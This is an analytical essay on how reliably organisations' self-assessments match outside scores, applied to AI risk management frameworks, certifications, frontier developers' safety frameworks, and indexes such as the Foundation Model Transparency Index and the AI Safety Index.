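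Bloom and colleagues also observe that many good managers underestimate their firms and many poor ones overestimate theirs. This pattern would appear whenever self-ratings were unrelated to quality, so it need not mean that poor managers lack self-knowledge. If every manager answered 7, those whose firms deserved a 4 would overrate them by three points, and those whose firms deserved a 9 would underrate them by two. Officials reported a similar pattern among air traffic providers and British departments, and some of it may have the same cause.

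The managers probably didn't know how other firms were run, which would fit a finding by Bloom and colleagues. When competition in a market grew, firms' interview scores tended to rise while managers' ratings of their own firms tended to fall, although the estimates for the self-ratings were less precise. Managers may learn from tough competitors what their own firm lacks. If so, the worse-managed of two industries could even have the higher self-ratings.

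### Questions that managers can answer

Managers can still report useful information about their firms. The US Census Bureau added a tick-box version of the survey to a compulsory questionnaire for manufacturers, and 85% of about 40,000 plants responded. Managers filled it in themselves, without an interviewer to judge their answers. Yet plants that reported more of the recommended practices were more productive, even compared with other plants in the same firm.

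The difference probably lies in what the managers had to know. A plant manager knows how often the plant reviews its output figures, but would have to know about other plants to say whether their own is better managed than average. Maturity questionnaires fall in between, because they cover specific practices but require staff to judge whether each one is "largely" or "partially" in place.

Feedback also seems to help firms judge themselves accurately. In *Do Well Managed Firms Make Better Forecasts?*, Bloom, Kawakubo and colleagues (2025) studied more than 20,000 British firms and found that the better-managed ones predicted their own turnover more accurately and knew that their forecasts were better. A firm finds out within a year or so how wrong its turnover forecast was, but a manager who rates the firm an 8 may never find out how wrong that rating was.

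### The price of an outside opinion

Tick-box surveys are cheaper, but Bloom, Lemos and colleagues conclude in *International data on measuring management practices* (2016) that open questions get better answers. Scur and colleagues put the cost of the full method at $300 to $500 per interview. Most of this pays for interviewers who can keep a busy manager talking and judge the answers, and for supervisors, one for every five interviewers, who listen to many of the calls and also score them.

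These interviews are much cheaper than the schemes described earlier. An FDA device appraisal cost up to $80,000, about 200 times as much as one interview, though its team spent days on site. The interviewers see no documents, and one interview is too unreliable for choosing a supplier. Scores are much more reliable when averaged over hundreds of firms, because random errors largely cancel out. But those averages are a poor guide to any single firm. In 2007 the United States had the highest average score and India the lowest, yet the best fifth of Indian firms outscored the average American one.

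Averaging more interviews per firm would make the scores more reliable. Starting from a correlation of 0.51, it would take about nine independent interviews per firm to reach 0.9, the level that Goldenson and colleagues cite as enough for practical decisions. At $400 each, that is $3,600 per firm, provided the firm has nine managers who know enough. More interviews would not remove an error that all nine share, such as one caused by the firm's habit of hiring good talkers.

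The blind design would also be hard to preserve if buyers used the scores. The grid is public, so a manager who knew that a contract depended on the call could learn to mention screens on every production line. The FDA could not keep its appraisers' questions secret for long either.

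## Company scores against AI risk frameworks

In the World Management Survey, factory managers could report specific practices but were poor judges of how well their firms were run. Companies now report their specific practices for managing AI risks, such as biased decisions, privacy breaches and security flaws, and also judge how well they manage those risks overall.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is one of the best-known guides to managing AI risks. NIST, the US standards agency, also wrote the 110 security requirements for defence contractors, which the Pentagon turned into a score. The AI framework is voluntary and has no official scoring. It is meant for organisations of any size in any industry, unlike the safety frameworks that leading AI developers write for their own models.

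### Four functions and no levels

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions.

| Function | What the company does | Example of a subcategory |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | It sets policies and responsibilities and builds a culture of managing risk. | Keep an inventory of AI systems (Govern 1.6) |
| Map | It works out what a system is for and whom it could affect. | Define how humans will oversee the system (Map 3.5) |
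| Measure | It tests and monitors the system. | Evaluate fairness and bias and document the results (Measure 2.11) |
| Manage | It decides which risks to deal with and responds to them. | Monitor the system after release (Manage 4.1) |

Each function is divided into categories and subcategories. Govern, for example, has 6 categories and 19 subcategories. Companies may choose which ones to apply, and NIST stresses that the framework is not a checklist. A company that applies five subcategories and one that applies them all can both truthfully say they use the framework.

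The subcategories describe results without defining levels of achievement, and some depend on standards that the company sets for itself. Under Measure 2.6, a company should show that a system's remaining risk does not exceed the company's risk tolerance, which it sets itself under Map 1.5. If two companies have equally risky chatbots, the one with the higher tolerance may meet Measure 2.6 while the other fails it. This flexibility makes sense in a guide for both banks and video game studios, but it makes it hard to turn the framework into a score that means the same thing at every company.

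The framework is also changing. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, the SI (super intelligence) Risk Management Framework 2.0, which keeps the four functions. If the subcategories change, scores from before and after may not be comparable, as happened with European air traffic providers.

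### How researchers added a score

Early maturity models for responsible AI mostly came from technology companies and consultancies. Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving AI Risk Management*, object that these companies have a stake in what counts as good practice. They also think the models assume a fixed order of progress. In Microsoft's model, support from senior management comes at the last stage, but in a start-up the founder is often the first person to care about responsible AI. One start-up worried that its lack of written policies would overshadow the work it was doing.

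Dotan and colleagues therefore built their own model on the NIST framework. It has 60 statements in nine topics. An evaluator, who may or may not work for the company, rates each statement as low, medium or high on three criteria:

- Coverage is how much of what NIST recommends the company does.
- Robustness is whether trained staff do the work regularly, with enough resources, under company-wide policies and with senior managers involved.
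- Input diversity is whether the company listens to a wide range of people inside and outside it.

A low rating earns one point, a medium rating two and a high rating three. The total determines the score.

| Total points | Score |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 4–5 | 2 |
| 6–7 | 3 |
| 8 | 4 |
| 9 | 5 |

### One company, two defensible scores

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Every quarter, two trained analysts follow a written procedure to check the software for bias by sex and ethnicity. They record the results, but senior managers don't see them. The analysts don't check for bias by age or disability. They consult the employers who buy the software but not the applicants. Two evaluators who accept all these facts could still rate the company differently on Measure 2.11, the subcategory on fairness and bias.

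| Criterion | Strict reading | Generous reading |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Medium, because the checks leave out age and disability | High, because NIST asks only about biases the company has identified, and it identified these two |
| Robustness | Medium, because senior managers are not involved | High, because trained staff do the checks regularly and follow a procedure |
| Input diversity | Low, because nobody asks the applicants | Medium, because customers have a say |
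| **Total points** | **5** | **8** |
| **Score** | **2** | **4** |

The evaluators never differ by more than one step on a criterion, but their final scores are two levels apart. The generous reading of coverage also perversely makes it easier for a company to get a high rating if it looks for fewer kinds of bias.

Small disagreements between evaluators matter most at the top of the scale. Scores of 4 and 5 each correspond to a single total, so a one-step difference on one criterion changes the score. Companies with these scores are also the most likely to advertise them.

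Dotan and colleagues expect such disagreements. They warn that their guidelines will probably lead to "vast variations in evaluator behaviors" and consider scoring AI responsibility inherently subjective. Evaluators must give evidence and reasons for each score, so a reader who disagrees can at least see why the evaluator chose it.

They also argue that a widely accepted framework makes it easier to compare organisations. This is partly true, because two companies that use the model at least answer questions about the same practices. But evaluators may score either the nine topics or the individual statements, and may assess either a single system or the whole company. They also skip statements that don't apply yet, so a company whose only AI system is still at the design stage would answer only 14 statements.

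The two examples in the paper show how much a score can depend on the choice of evidence. Dotan and colleagues rated OpenAI and the language-learning company Duolingo on how well they measure risks, using one public document from each. OpenAI got a 1 and Duolingo got a 3. OpenAI's document was a 1,200-word statement about its general approach to safety, while Duolingo's was 18 pages of standards for a single product, its English test. OpenAI later published a 27-page framework that Dotan and colleagues call very detailed, though it covers only catastrophic risks. An evaluator who included it might have scored OpenAI higher. The examples are meant to illustrate the method and would be a poor basis for ranking the two companies.

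### Executives' impressions and their own detailed answers

The best-known test of whether companies overrate their handling of AI risks is a survey by the consultancy BCG, *Are You Overestimating Your Responsible AI Maturity?* It reported that 55% of respondents overestimated their maturity (BCG, 2021).

BCG surveyed one manager or executive at each of 1,034 organisations with at least 2,000 employees. Respondents first chose one of four options to describe their organisation's overall progress on responsible AI. They then answered 21 questions about areas such as fairness, privacy and security, and BCG used the answers to sort the organisations into four stages.

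| Overall view | Share | Stage based on the 21 answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No progress | 2% | Lagging | 14% |
| Principles defined | 11% | Developing | 34% |
| Partially implemented | 52% | Advanced | 31% |
| Fully implemented | 35% | Leading | 21% |

Of the organisations that claimed full implementation, 54% had overestimated their progress by BCG's measure.

Each executive supplied both the general impression and the specific answers it was compared with, so this was not an audit. The survey suggests that executives' general impressions were more favourable than their specific answers. If those answers were also too generous, the organisations were even further behind than BCG thought.

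The 55% figure also depends on how BCG matched the two scales, which it does not explain. BCG grouped organisations with similar answers and named the groups. An executive at a "developing" organisation could reasonably say that it had "partially implemented" responsible AI. If BCG expected such an executive to claim only that the organisation had defined its principles, it would have counted the answer as an overestimate. Since 34% of organisations were "developing", such answers could account for up to 34 of the 55 percentage points.

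BCG gives no figure for underestimates, but some organisations must have underrated themselves. If 54% of those claiming full implementation were wrong, the 46% who were right make up about 16% of the whole sample. But 21% of the sample had reached the top stage, "leading", so at least 5% of the sample had reached it without claiming full implementation.

BCG advises companies on AI, so it benefits when executives believe they are further behind than they thought. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so the 55% figure may no longer hold.

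Accenture, another consultancy, worked with Stanford University on a survey that also sorts companies into four stages based on their own answers. The survey left out companies with no responsible-AI initiatives, so a company compared with its average will look worse than it would against the average for all companies.

Companies also tend to report general commitments more often than specific practices. Dotan and colleagues cite an analysis of public disclosures in which about 76% of large companies reported ethics commitments, specialist staff or public advocacy on AI ethics in 2022. Only 9% reported documenting their data and models, and 2% reported keeping a log of incidents. Some of the others may have done this work without disclosing it. Still, companies will probably give a much more flattering picture of themselves in a survey if they are asked whether they are "committed to responsible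 AI" than if they are asked to show their incident log.

### Registries and certificates

Survey results rarely help a customer learn about a particular supplier. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, runs a public registry to help such customers. In October 2025, it launched STAR for AI, which adds AI services to the registry (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). Companies describe how they meet the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026), the June 2026 version of the matrix has 247 control objectives in 18 areas.

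Companies can also seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. The table compares this certificate with the options that the Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes.

| | Who judges | Evidence | Scope | What is public |
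|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR for AI level 1 | The company | Its answers to a questionnaire | An AI service | The self-assessment |
| Level 1 with "Valid-AI-ted" | Software | The same answers | An AI service | The self-assessment and a badge |
| STAR for AI level 2 | An outside auditor | An audit, as well as the questionnaire | An AI service | A registry listing and a badge |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An outside certification body | An audit of the management system | The part of the organisation that the company puts forward | A certificate that states the scope |

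The STAR levels show who checked a company's claims, not how well the company manages AI, so they are no better than the Pentagon's certification levels for ranking suppliers.

Companies at level 2 may also have passed different audits. A company can start from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate (a general standard for information security), or a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor examines a service provider's controls. It then extends the audit to the AI Controls Matrix. A customer who cares about AI in particular therefore has reason to ask which of these the supplier started from.

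ISO/IEC 42001 certification also covers less than it may seem to. The Alliance says the certificate shows that a management system exists, while the AI Controls Matrix adds specific controls for AI and cloud security. A company could have a procedure for approving new models and still approve a biased one. Like the Pentagon's certificate, the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate records a pass rather than a grade.

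Companies choose and pay their certification bodies, much as software suppliers chose and paid CMM appraisers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for audits of leading AI companies, recommends standard terms that would prevent these companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. It also calls for reports to state the audit's scope and how much assurance it provides. Certificates for ordinary companies would be more informative if they included the same details.

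Some proposed audits would grade AI systems. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes that outside assessors use a matrix with columns labelled "Basic", "Intermediate" and "Industry-Leading", then grade the entire system. A customer could learn more from a grade than from a pass. But if "industry-leading" means ahead of other companies, the standard rises as the industry improves, so a system could lose its top grade without getting worse.

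### Software that scores self-assessments

The Alliance's registry had relied on self-assessments for cloud services long before it covered AI. According to THE Journal's *Cloud Security Auditing Tool Uses AI to Validate Providers' Security Assessments* (2025), the quality of the submissions varied and customers often had to interpret them on their own. In June 2025 the Alliance introduced Valid-AI-ted, which uses AI to score the answers. Companies that score high enough get a badge. The tool became available for AI questionnaires that November.

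Automated scoring makes companies easier to compare because the same software can apply the same standard to all of them, whereas national authorities in air traffic may differ in strictness. The software can also score every submission, which would be expensive with human assessors.

The software evaluates only what companies write about themselves. If a company describes an excellent procedure for testing its models but never follows it, even good software may consistently give the description a high score. The badge is therefore better evidence that a company's answers are complete and clear than that they are true.

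SecurityInfoWatch's *Cloud Security Alliance brings AI-assisted auditing to cloud computing* reports that companies also receive feedback on every control, whether they pass or fail, and can revise and resubmit their answers. Members of the Alliance can submit as often as they like for free. A company can use the feedback to fix real gaps, or it can simply rewrite its answers until it passes. The 1987 questionnaire for defence contractors had a similar weakness, since bidders knew the right answers in advance.

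Level 2 also uses automated scoring. When the Cloud Security Alliance set up level 2, the requirements included a questionnaire scored by Valid-AI-ted, according to its *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*. A customer could easily assume that a human auditor produced every part of a level 2 result.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* states that companies submit the AI questionnaire at both levels. For level 2 companies, the Alliance could check how accurate the company's answers and the software's scores are by comparing both with the auditor's findings on the same controls.

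### How far assessors agree about AI

Even outside assessors may disagree, as the SPICE trials showed for software. A small test from October 2026 suggests that AI security has the same problem. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026), two assessors rated 15 security controls in each of two open-source AI projects, KServe and vLLM, on a scale from 0 to 3. Both worked from the same frozen copies of the projects' files.

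| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Identical ratings | 60% |
| Ratings at most one level apart | 97% |
| Kappa | 0.41 |
| Kappa, with less weight on small disagreements | 0.58 or 0.73, depending on the weights |

A kappa of 0.41 would have been in the bottom quarter of the SPICE cases, although the scales and controls were different. The weighted figures are higher because nearly all the disagreements were by one level. They are adequate for a rough picture, but not for a customer who requires level 2 on every control. The published ratings show that the assessors disagreed about whether 5 of the 30 controls reached level 2.

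When the two assessors disagreed, the first gave the higher rating five times and the second seven times, so there is no sign that one was systematically stricter. Because these differences partly cancelled out, the averages were much closer than the individual ratings. For vLLM both assessors averaged 0.80, and for KServe they averaged 1.07 and 1.27. Both gave KServe a higher average than vLLM, even though they disagreed on more than half of KServe's controls.

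Huang and colleagues found that many of the disagreements between assessors arose when a project's documents described a practice but no file showed that anyone enforced it. For instance, one assessor gave KServe's vulnerability scanning a 0 and the other gave it a 2. Companies assessing themselves would probably face this problem constantly, because staff can point to a policy for almost anything. The researchers chose the lower rating in unclear cases, which penalises projects that do the work without leaving a public record.

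The researchers call their framework "deterministic" because its formula always produces the same result from the same ratings. People still supply those ratings, so two assessors can enter different ones.

The choice of formula also mattered. The researchers calculated how easily attackers could use 54 techniques against each of five projects. Under their main formula, the totals ranged from 198 for the safest project to 324, the worst possible. Under a stricter formula, which rated each defence by its weakest control, all five projects scored 324, and strengthening several controls made no difference. Rating defences this way can make a fairly secure project look the same as a very insecure one.

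These results come from two assessors and two projects whose files are public. A company's assessors would also have to judge interviews and internal documents, which leave more room for interpretation.

*AgentStripes* (2026), a maturity model for AI agents, reports how closely three judges agreed when they rated many projects. It uses Krippendorff's alpha, which is unrelated to Cronbach's alpha and, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. Values ranged from 0.95 for whether developers had specified the inputs to an agent's tools, to 0.00 for whether its instructions were explicit and had an owner.

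The item scored zero on this measure even though 75 of its 76 ratings were identical. Like kappa, the measure is unreliable when ratings vary so little. The item's weakness is that it doesn't distinguish between projects.

*AgentStripes* planned to check whether the passages the judges quoted supported their ratings, but it had no independent raters, so it did not run the check.

### No comparison with audits

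There seems to be no published study comparing the scores companies give themselves on an AI risk framework with an independent audit of the same companies. BCG had only the companies' own answers, and the two tests of agreement included no self-assessments.

We therefore don't know whether companies overrate their management of AI risks on average, or by how much. The gap between British departments' cyber scores and their reviewers' scores makes overrating plausible, but we can't use it to correct AI scores. A buyer who subtracted one level from every supplier's score would unfairly penalise the honest ones and might still leave the others' scores too high.

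### Scoring as an internal tool

Self-assessment can still be useful to the company that does it. Dotan and colleagues' model aims to help organisations understand where they stand and how to improve, and a score can do that even if it can't be compared with other organisations' scores. They based their robustness criterion on NIST's implementation tiers for privacy and cybersecurity, which were also meant for setting priorities within an organisation.

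BCG's survey also contains an argument for self-assessment. The executives' detailed answers often contradicted their belief that the work was finished, so a company may discover gaps by answering specific questions, even without an outsider. BCG points out that a company that thinks it has finished is unlikely to invest more.

The pattern of scores can be more useful than the total. Dotan and colleagues suggest averaging the scores for each NIST function. A company that scores high on Govern and low on everything else may have policies that nobody follows. One that scores high on Govern and Manage but low on Map and Measure may be working hard to manage risks it doesn't understand.

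To track a company's progress, evaluators have to apply the same standards each year. If the company with the hiring software replaced its strict evaluator with a generous one, its score would rise from 2 to 4 even though nothing else had changed. Writing down the reasons for each rating would reveal this. The company could also have two people rate the same evidence separately, as in the SPICE trials, to see how much of a year's "improvement" might just be disagreement between raters. NIST recommends involving internal experts who did not build the system, independent assessors, or both, so the second rater need not come from outside the company.

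## Frontier AI developers: what they report and what outsiders score

Developers of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, mostly write their own lists of practices, whereas companies that apply the NIST framework or seek an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate use someone else's. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies for preventing catastrophes such as an AI-assisted attack with a biological weapon. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that twelve companies kept the promise and six did not.

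A typical framework names some dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each and describes safeguards for models that reach it. The company chooses the risks, sets the thresholds and decides whether its own model has reached them. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can decide without the group, and a board committee can reverse their decision. Anthropic's 2025 policy promised outside reviews about once a year, but these would check only whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether the procedures had kept the risks low.

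A developer's statement that its model is below a threshold is therefore a self-assessment, and each developer uses its own scale.

### Two thresholds for one risk

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have thresholds for models that could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, and OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines the two levels that apply to them. Stelling and colleagues quote the wording in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework.

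| Company | Threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | The model could amplify existing routes to severe harm. |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | The model could open up unprecedented new routes to severe harm. |
| Google DeepMind | The model provides "uplift in reference scenarios", meaning help beyond what people would have without it. |

Suppose a model makes people with some laboratory training much more likely to succeed with a known method of producing a pathogen, but offers no new method. By these definitions, the model is above OpenAI's High threshold and below its Critical one, so OpenAI could truthfully say that the model had not reached Critical. At Google DeepMind, the result would depend on whether the reference scenarios included people and methods like these. If both companies report "threshold not reached", a reader can't tell whose model is more dangerous.

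Companies can also differ in how they treat doubt. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities for cyberattacks in Astra, a then-unreleased model. A developer that required positive proof could report from the same test results that its model was below the Critical threshold.

Thresholds also change between versions. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for models that substantially speed up AI research, and gave twice the pace of 2020–2024 as an example. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". A model will have to do more to reach the threshold if the company includes recent years, when AI was already speeding up research, in those rates.

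Some release rules depend on what competitors do. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify a release by comparing the added risk with that of competitors' models. Two companies could therefore release equally dangerous models a month apart, and only the second might comply with its own framework.

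### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Outsiders can't see most of what happens inside these companies, so several groups score what the companies disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, has 100 yes/no indicators covering topics such as training data, risk tests and whistleblower protection. A company gets a point for disclosing the information, whatever it shows, so publishing its energy use gets the point even if that use is very high.

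The researchers have changed the Foundation Model Transparency Index's method twice. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes the first change, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the second. The 2025 edition seems to be the latest.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
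| Source | The researchers searched public material | The developers wrote reports | Seven developers wrote reports, and the researchers wrote the other six from public material |
| Indicators | 100 | The same 100 | 55 new, 36 altered, 9 unchanged |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

Most of the 21-point rise in 2024 came from information that developers had never published, covering an average of 16.6 indicators per developer. The public learned more when the researchers published the reports. But the developers disclosed this information because the researchers had asked for it, so the rise is poor evidence that they had become more open in their own documents.

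A smaller part of the rise may come from public information that the researchers overlooked in 2023. In 2025 they searched for information on six companies both by hand and with an AI agent. On average, for each company, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators and missed information they had found on 8.

### How much transparency fell in 2025

The average then fell by 17 points, but the set of companies had partly changed, and two of those scored in both years had stopped writing their own reports. Both differences can be removed using the published scores.

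| Companies compared | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies scored in each year | 58 | 41 | −17 |
| The nine scored in both years | 55 | 49 | −6 |
| The seven that wrote their own reports in both years | 56 | 54 | −2 |

Most of the fall disappears. Even the last row isn't a clean comparison, because the researchers made some indicators stricter and relaxed others. So there is little evidence of a general decline in disclosure among companies that fill in the form themselves.

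Individual companies' scores moved in both directions, though, with IBM gaining 31 points and Meta losing 29. Some of the losses clearly reflect reduced disclosure. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much data it had used for training. Companies also became less willing to submit reports. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to do so, but only 30% did in 2025.

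Within the 2025 edition, scores still depend on who wrote the company's report. The seven companies that wrote their own averaged 54 points, and the six whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25. To check whether the second group is simply more secretive, Wan and colleagues used six indicators that anyone can verify, such as whether a model is available to download. The first group averaged 4.6 out of 6 on these and the second 3.5, which is about a quarter lower. On the full Index, the second group's average is more than half lower. The companies therefore probably do differ in openness, but much of the gap seems to come from who wrote the report. Anthropic scored 46 with a report the researchers wrote, and Google scored 41 with its own, so the real difference between them may be larger.

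### Agreement and appeals

In 2025, two researchers independently scored each of the 1,300 answers and agreed on 89.4% of them. Wan and colleagues don't give a kappa, but we can estimate one. The final average was about 41, after the companies' responses had added about 10 points, so the two scorers must have initially awarded points for roughly 31% of the indicators. Chance alone would produce 57% agreement (0.31² + 0.69²), which makes kappa about 0.75. That is well above the median of 0.62 in the SPICE trials, but the task was easier because the researchers were looking for specific facts in the same documents and had only two possible ratings.

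The companies then had a week to respond to their initial scores, and many e-mailed or met with the researchers. On average, companies clarified or corrected their disclosures on 19 indicators and gained 10 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. The average gain is larger than the gap between OpenAI (35) and Google (41), so a company's rank can depend on how much effort it puts into this stage.

Companies also gave reasons for withholding information. For 27 indicators, Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary. Google argued that figures on computing power could help competitors and attackers work out how it builds its models. One company that declined to take part thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for firms that sell to businesses. But the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, so having business customers can't be a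 general obstacle to transparency.

### Twelve safety frameworks against 65 criteria

The Transparency Index treats a company's risk thresholds as one more fact to disclose. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a more detailed assessment, grading safety frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, such as robustness. Stelling and colleagues, from the non-profit SaferAI, assessed all twelve published frameworks against 65 narrower criteria, which they took from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

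One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. Every company scored below 25% on defining this maximum in terms an outsider could check. A firm promise ("we will") scores higher than a vague one ("we may").

Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%, followed by G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, with 24%. Cohere was last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because of the standard, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. A company that copied whichever framework scored best on each criterion would get 54%. That figure may be slightly too high, because choosing the highest of twelve scores also picks out any that were too generous.

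One researcher scored three of the four groups of criteria, and a second scored the fourth. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This probably improved the scores, but without two independent sets, readers can't tell how far the researchers differed. The team published a quotation and its reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so anyone can rescore the frameworks. None of the other schemes described so far makes its ratings so easy to check.

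Small gaps in the ranking mean little. In the middle of the scale, one step on a criterion is worth 25 percentage points. If all 65 criteria counted equally, one step would move the overall score by about 0.4 points (25/65). Scoring three criteria one step differently could therefore put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, or Google DeepMind (20%) ahead of Meta (21%).

G42's third place needs particular caution because SaferAI helped write the company's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. The score may still be correct, since people who know what a good framework should contain can help a company write one. But G42 may have had an advantage over competitors without such help, as a bidder with a well-informed consultant would have had on the 1987 software questionnaire.

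### Promises and conduct

Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks, and they stress that a company may do more or less than it has written down. They mention that xAI had promised in its framework to share test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, a document that describes a model and its test results. A company with careful engineers but a short framework would score too low.

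Companies also get credit under the criteria for having a process, even if the process is poor. A developer that sets a precise threshold gets credit even if the threshold is so high that a dangerous model would stay below it. This may help explain why some smaller companies did well on individual criteria, since a company whose models are far from dangerous can easily promise strict measures for when they become dangerous.

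Rankings change when the evidence includes more than frameworks. AI Lab Watch, a website whose scores also cover areas such as safety research, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead. Both results could be correct, because Meta had made more explicit promises about modelling threats and monitoring released models. To judge which company is safer, a reader would have to decide how much weight to give such promises.

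### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' records as well as their promises. The Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, compiled evidence on nine companies up to June 2026. It used 37 indicators, including safety test results, past incidents, military use, frameworks and whistleblowing policies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. The overall grade is the average of the six area grades.

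Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The reviewers had no fixed weights for the indicators, so one could base a grade mostly on a company's incidents and another mostly on its test results. This lets experts use their judgement, but it also makes the grades harder to interpret. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot measure how far the reviewers agreed. If three reviewers gave a company a B and three gave it a D, it would get a C, the same as a company that all six graded C.

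News coverage concentrated on ranks and grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), for example, reported that xAI had dropped from fourth place to seventh. Some of these changes depended on small differences in scores. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C with an average of 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. Slightly higher grades from two or three reviewers would have prevented the downgrade.

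We also can't tell from the grades how much of xAI's fall reflects worse conduct. The Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. But xAI had also, for the first time, failed to answer the Institute's questionnaire. This left the reviewers with less information and counted against xAI directly, because one of the 37 indicators is whether a company answered. The Institute had also added two indicators since the previous edition, and one new reviewer had joined the panel.

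The Index and the SaferAI study overlap on safety frameworks, so it is tempting to use one to confirm the other.

| Company | Framework score from Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade in the AI Safety Index | Overall grade in the AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

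The two assessments rank the companies in nearly the same order, but they aren't independent, because the Institute took its indicators for this area from SaferAI and gave the reviewers SaferAI's evidence. The levels are far apart, since most people would read 34% as a fail and B− as a decent grade. Companies revised some of their frameworks between the two assessments, but different standards probably explain most of the gap.

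Neither assessment seems to include the companies' replies to their scores, which is a weakness because such replies raised the average Transparency Index score by 10 points. Five of the nine companies answered the Institute's questionnaire before the grading, but answers given beforehand can't correct mistakes in the result. The Institute also acknowledges that it could not verify the companies' claims and had to assume that official reports were true.

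The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous, a change anyone can check in the documents. Anthropic published long explanations when it removed its pledge in early 2026, but Stelling and colleagues found that other companies had changed their frameworks without giving clear reasons. This makes it hard to tell whether those companies had learned something or lowered their standards.

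### Reports to the G7

Governments have started to collect developers' statements in a more standard form. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for AI developers. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a voluntary form for companies to report how they follow the code. OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced the first reports, from 19 organisations. The first round eventually produced 25 reports, according to OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

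OECD's *G7 reporting framework* page names "comparability of risk mitigation measures" as one aim of the framework. A common form makes it easier to find two companies' answers to the same question, but the answers are still the companies' own accounts. If one company describes its testing in ten pages and another in one, the first may test more, or may just have more people to write reports.

In May 2026 the OECD launched a second version of the form, with changes to help small and medium-sized companies take part. More than 50 companies had pledged to complete it, according to the OECD (2026). A small firm that uses another company's model faces different risks from the firm that built it, so their reports will be harder to compare. The new form may also complicate comparisons with the first round.

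The AI Safety Index gives companies credit for submitting a Hiroshima report. That is reasonable in an area called "information sharing", but it means a company can improve its grade by describing its existing practices.

### What the law requires

California and the European Union have turned some of these voluntary statements into legal duties. Stelling and colleagues summarise both sets of rules.

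| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | Large frontier developers | Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks |
| What they must do | Publish a safety framework, which must also cover models used inside the company | Comply with the Act, which they can show by signing the code or in another way |
| Who sets the standard | Largely the company | The code has criteria that signatories' frameworks must meet |
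| Who sees the framework | The public | The EU's AI Office |

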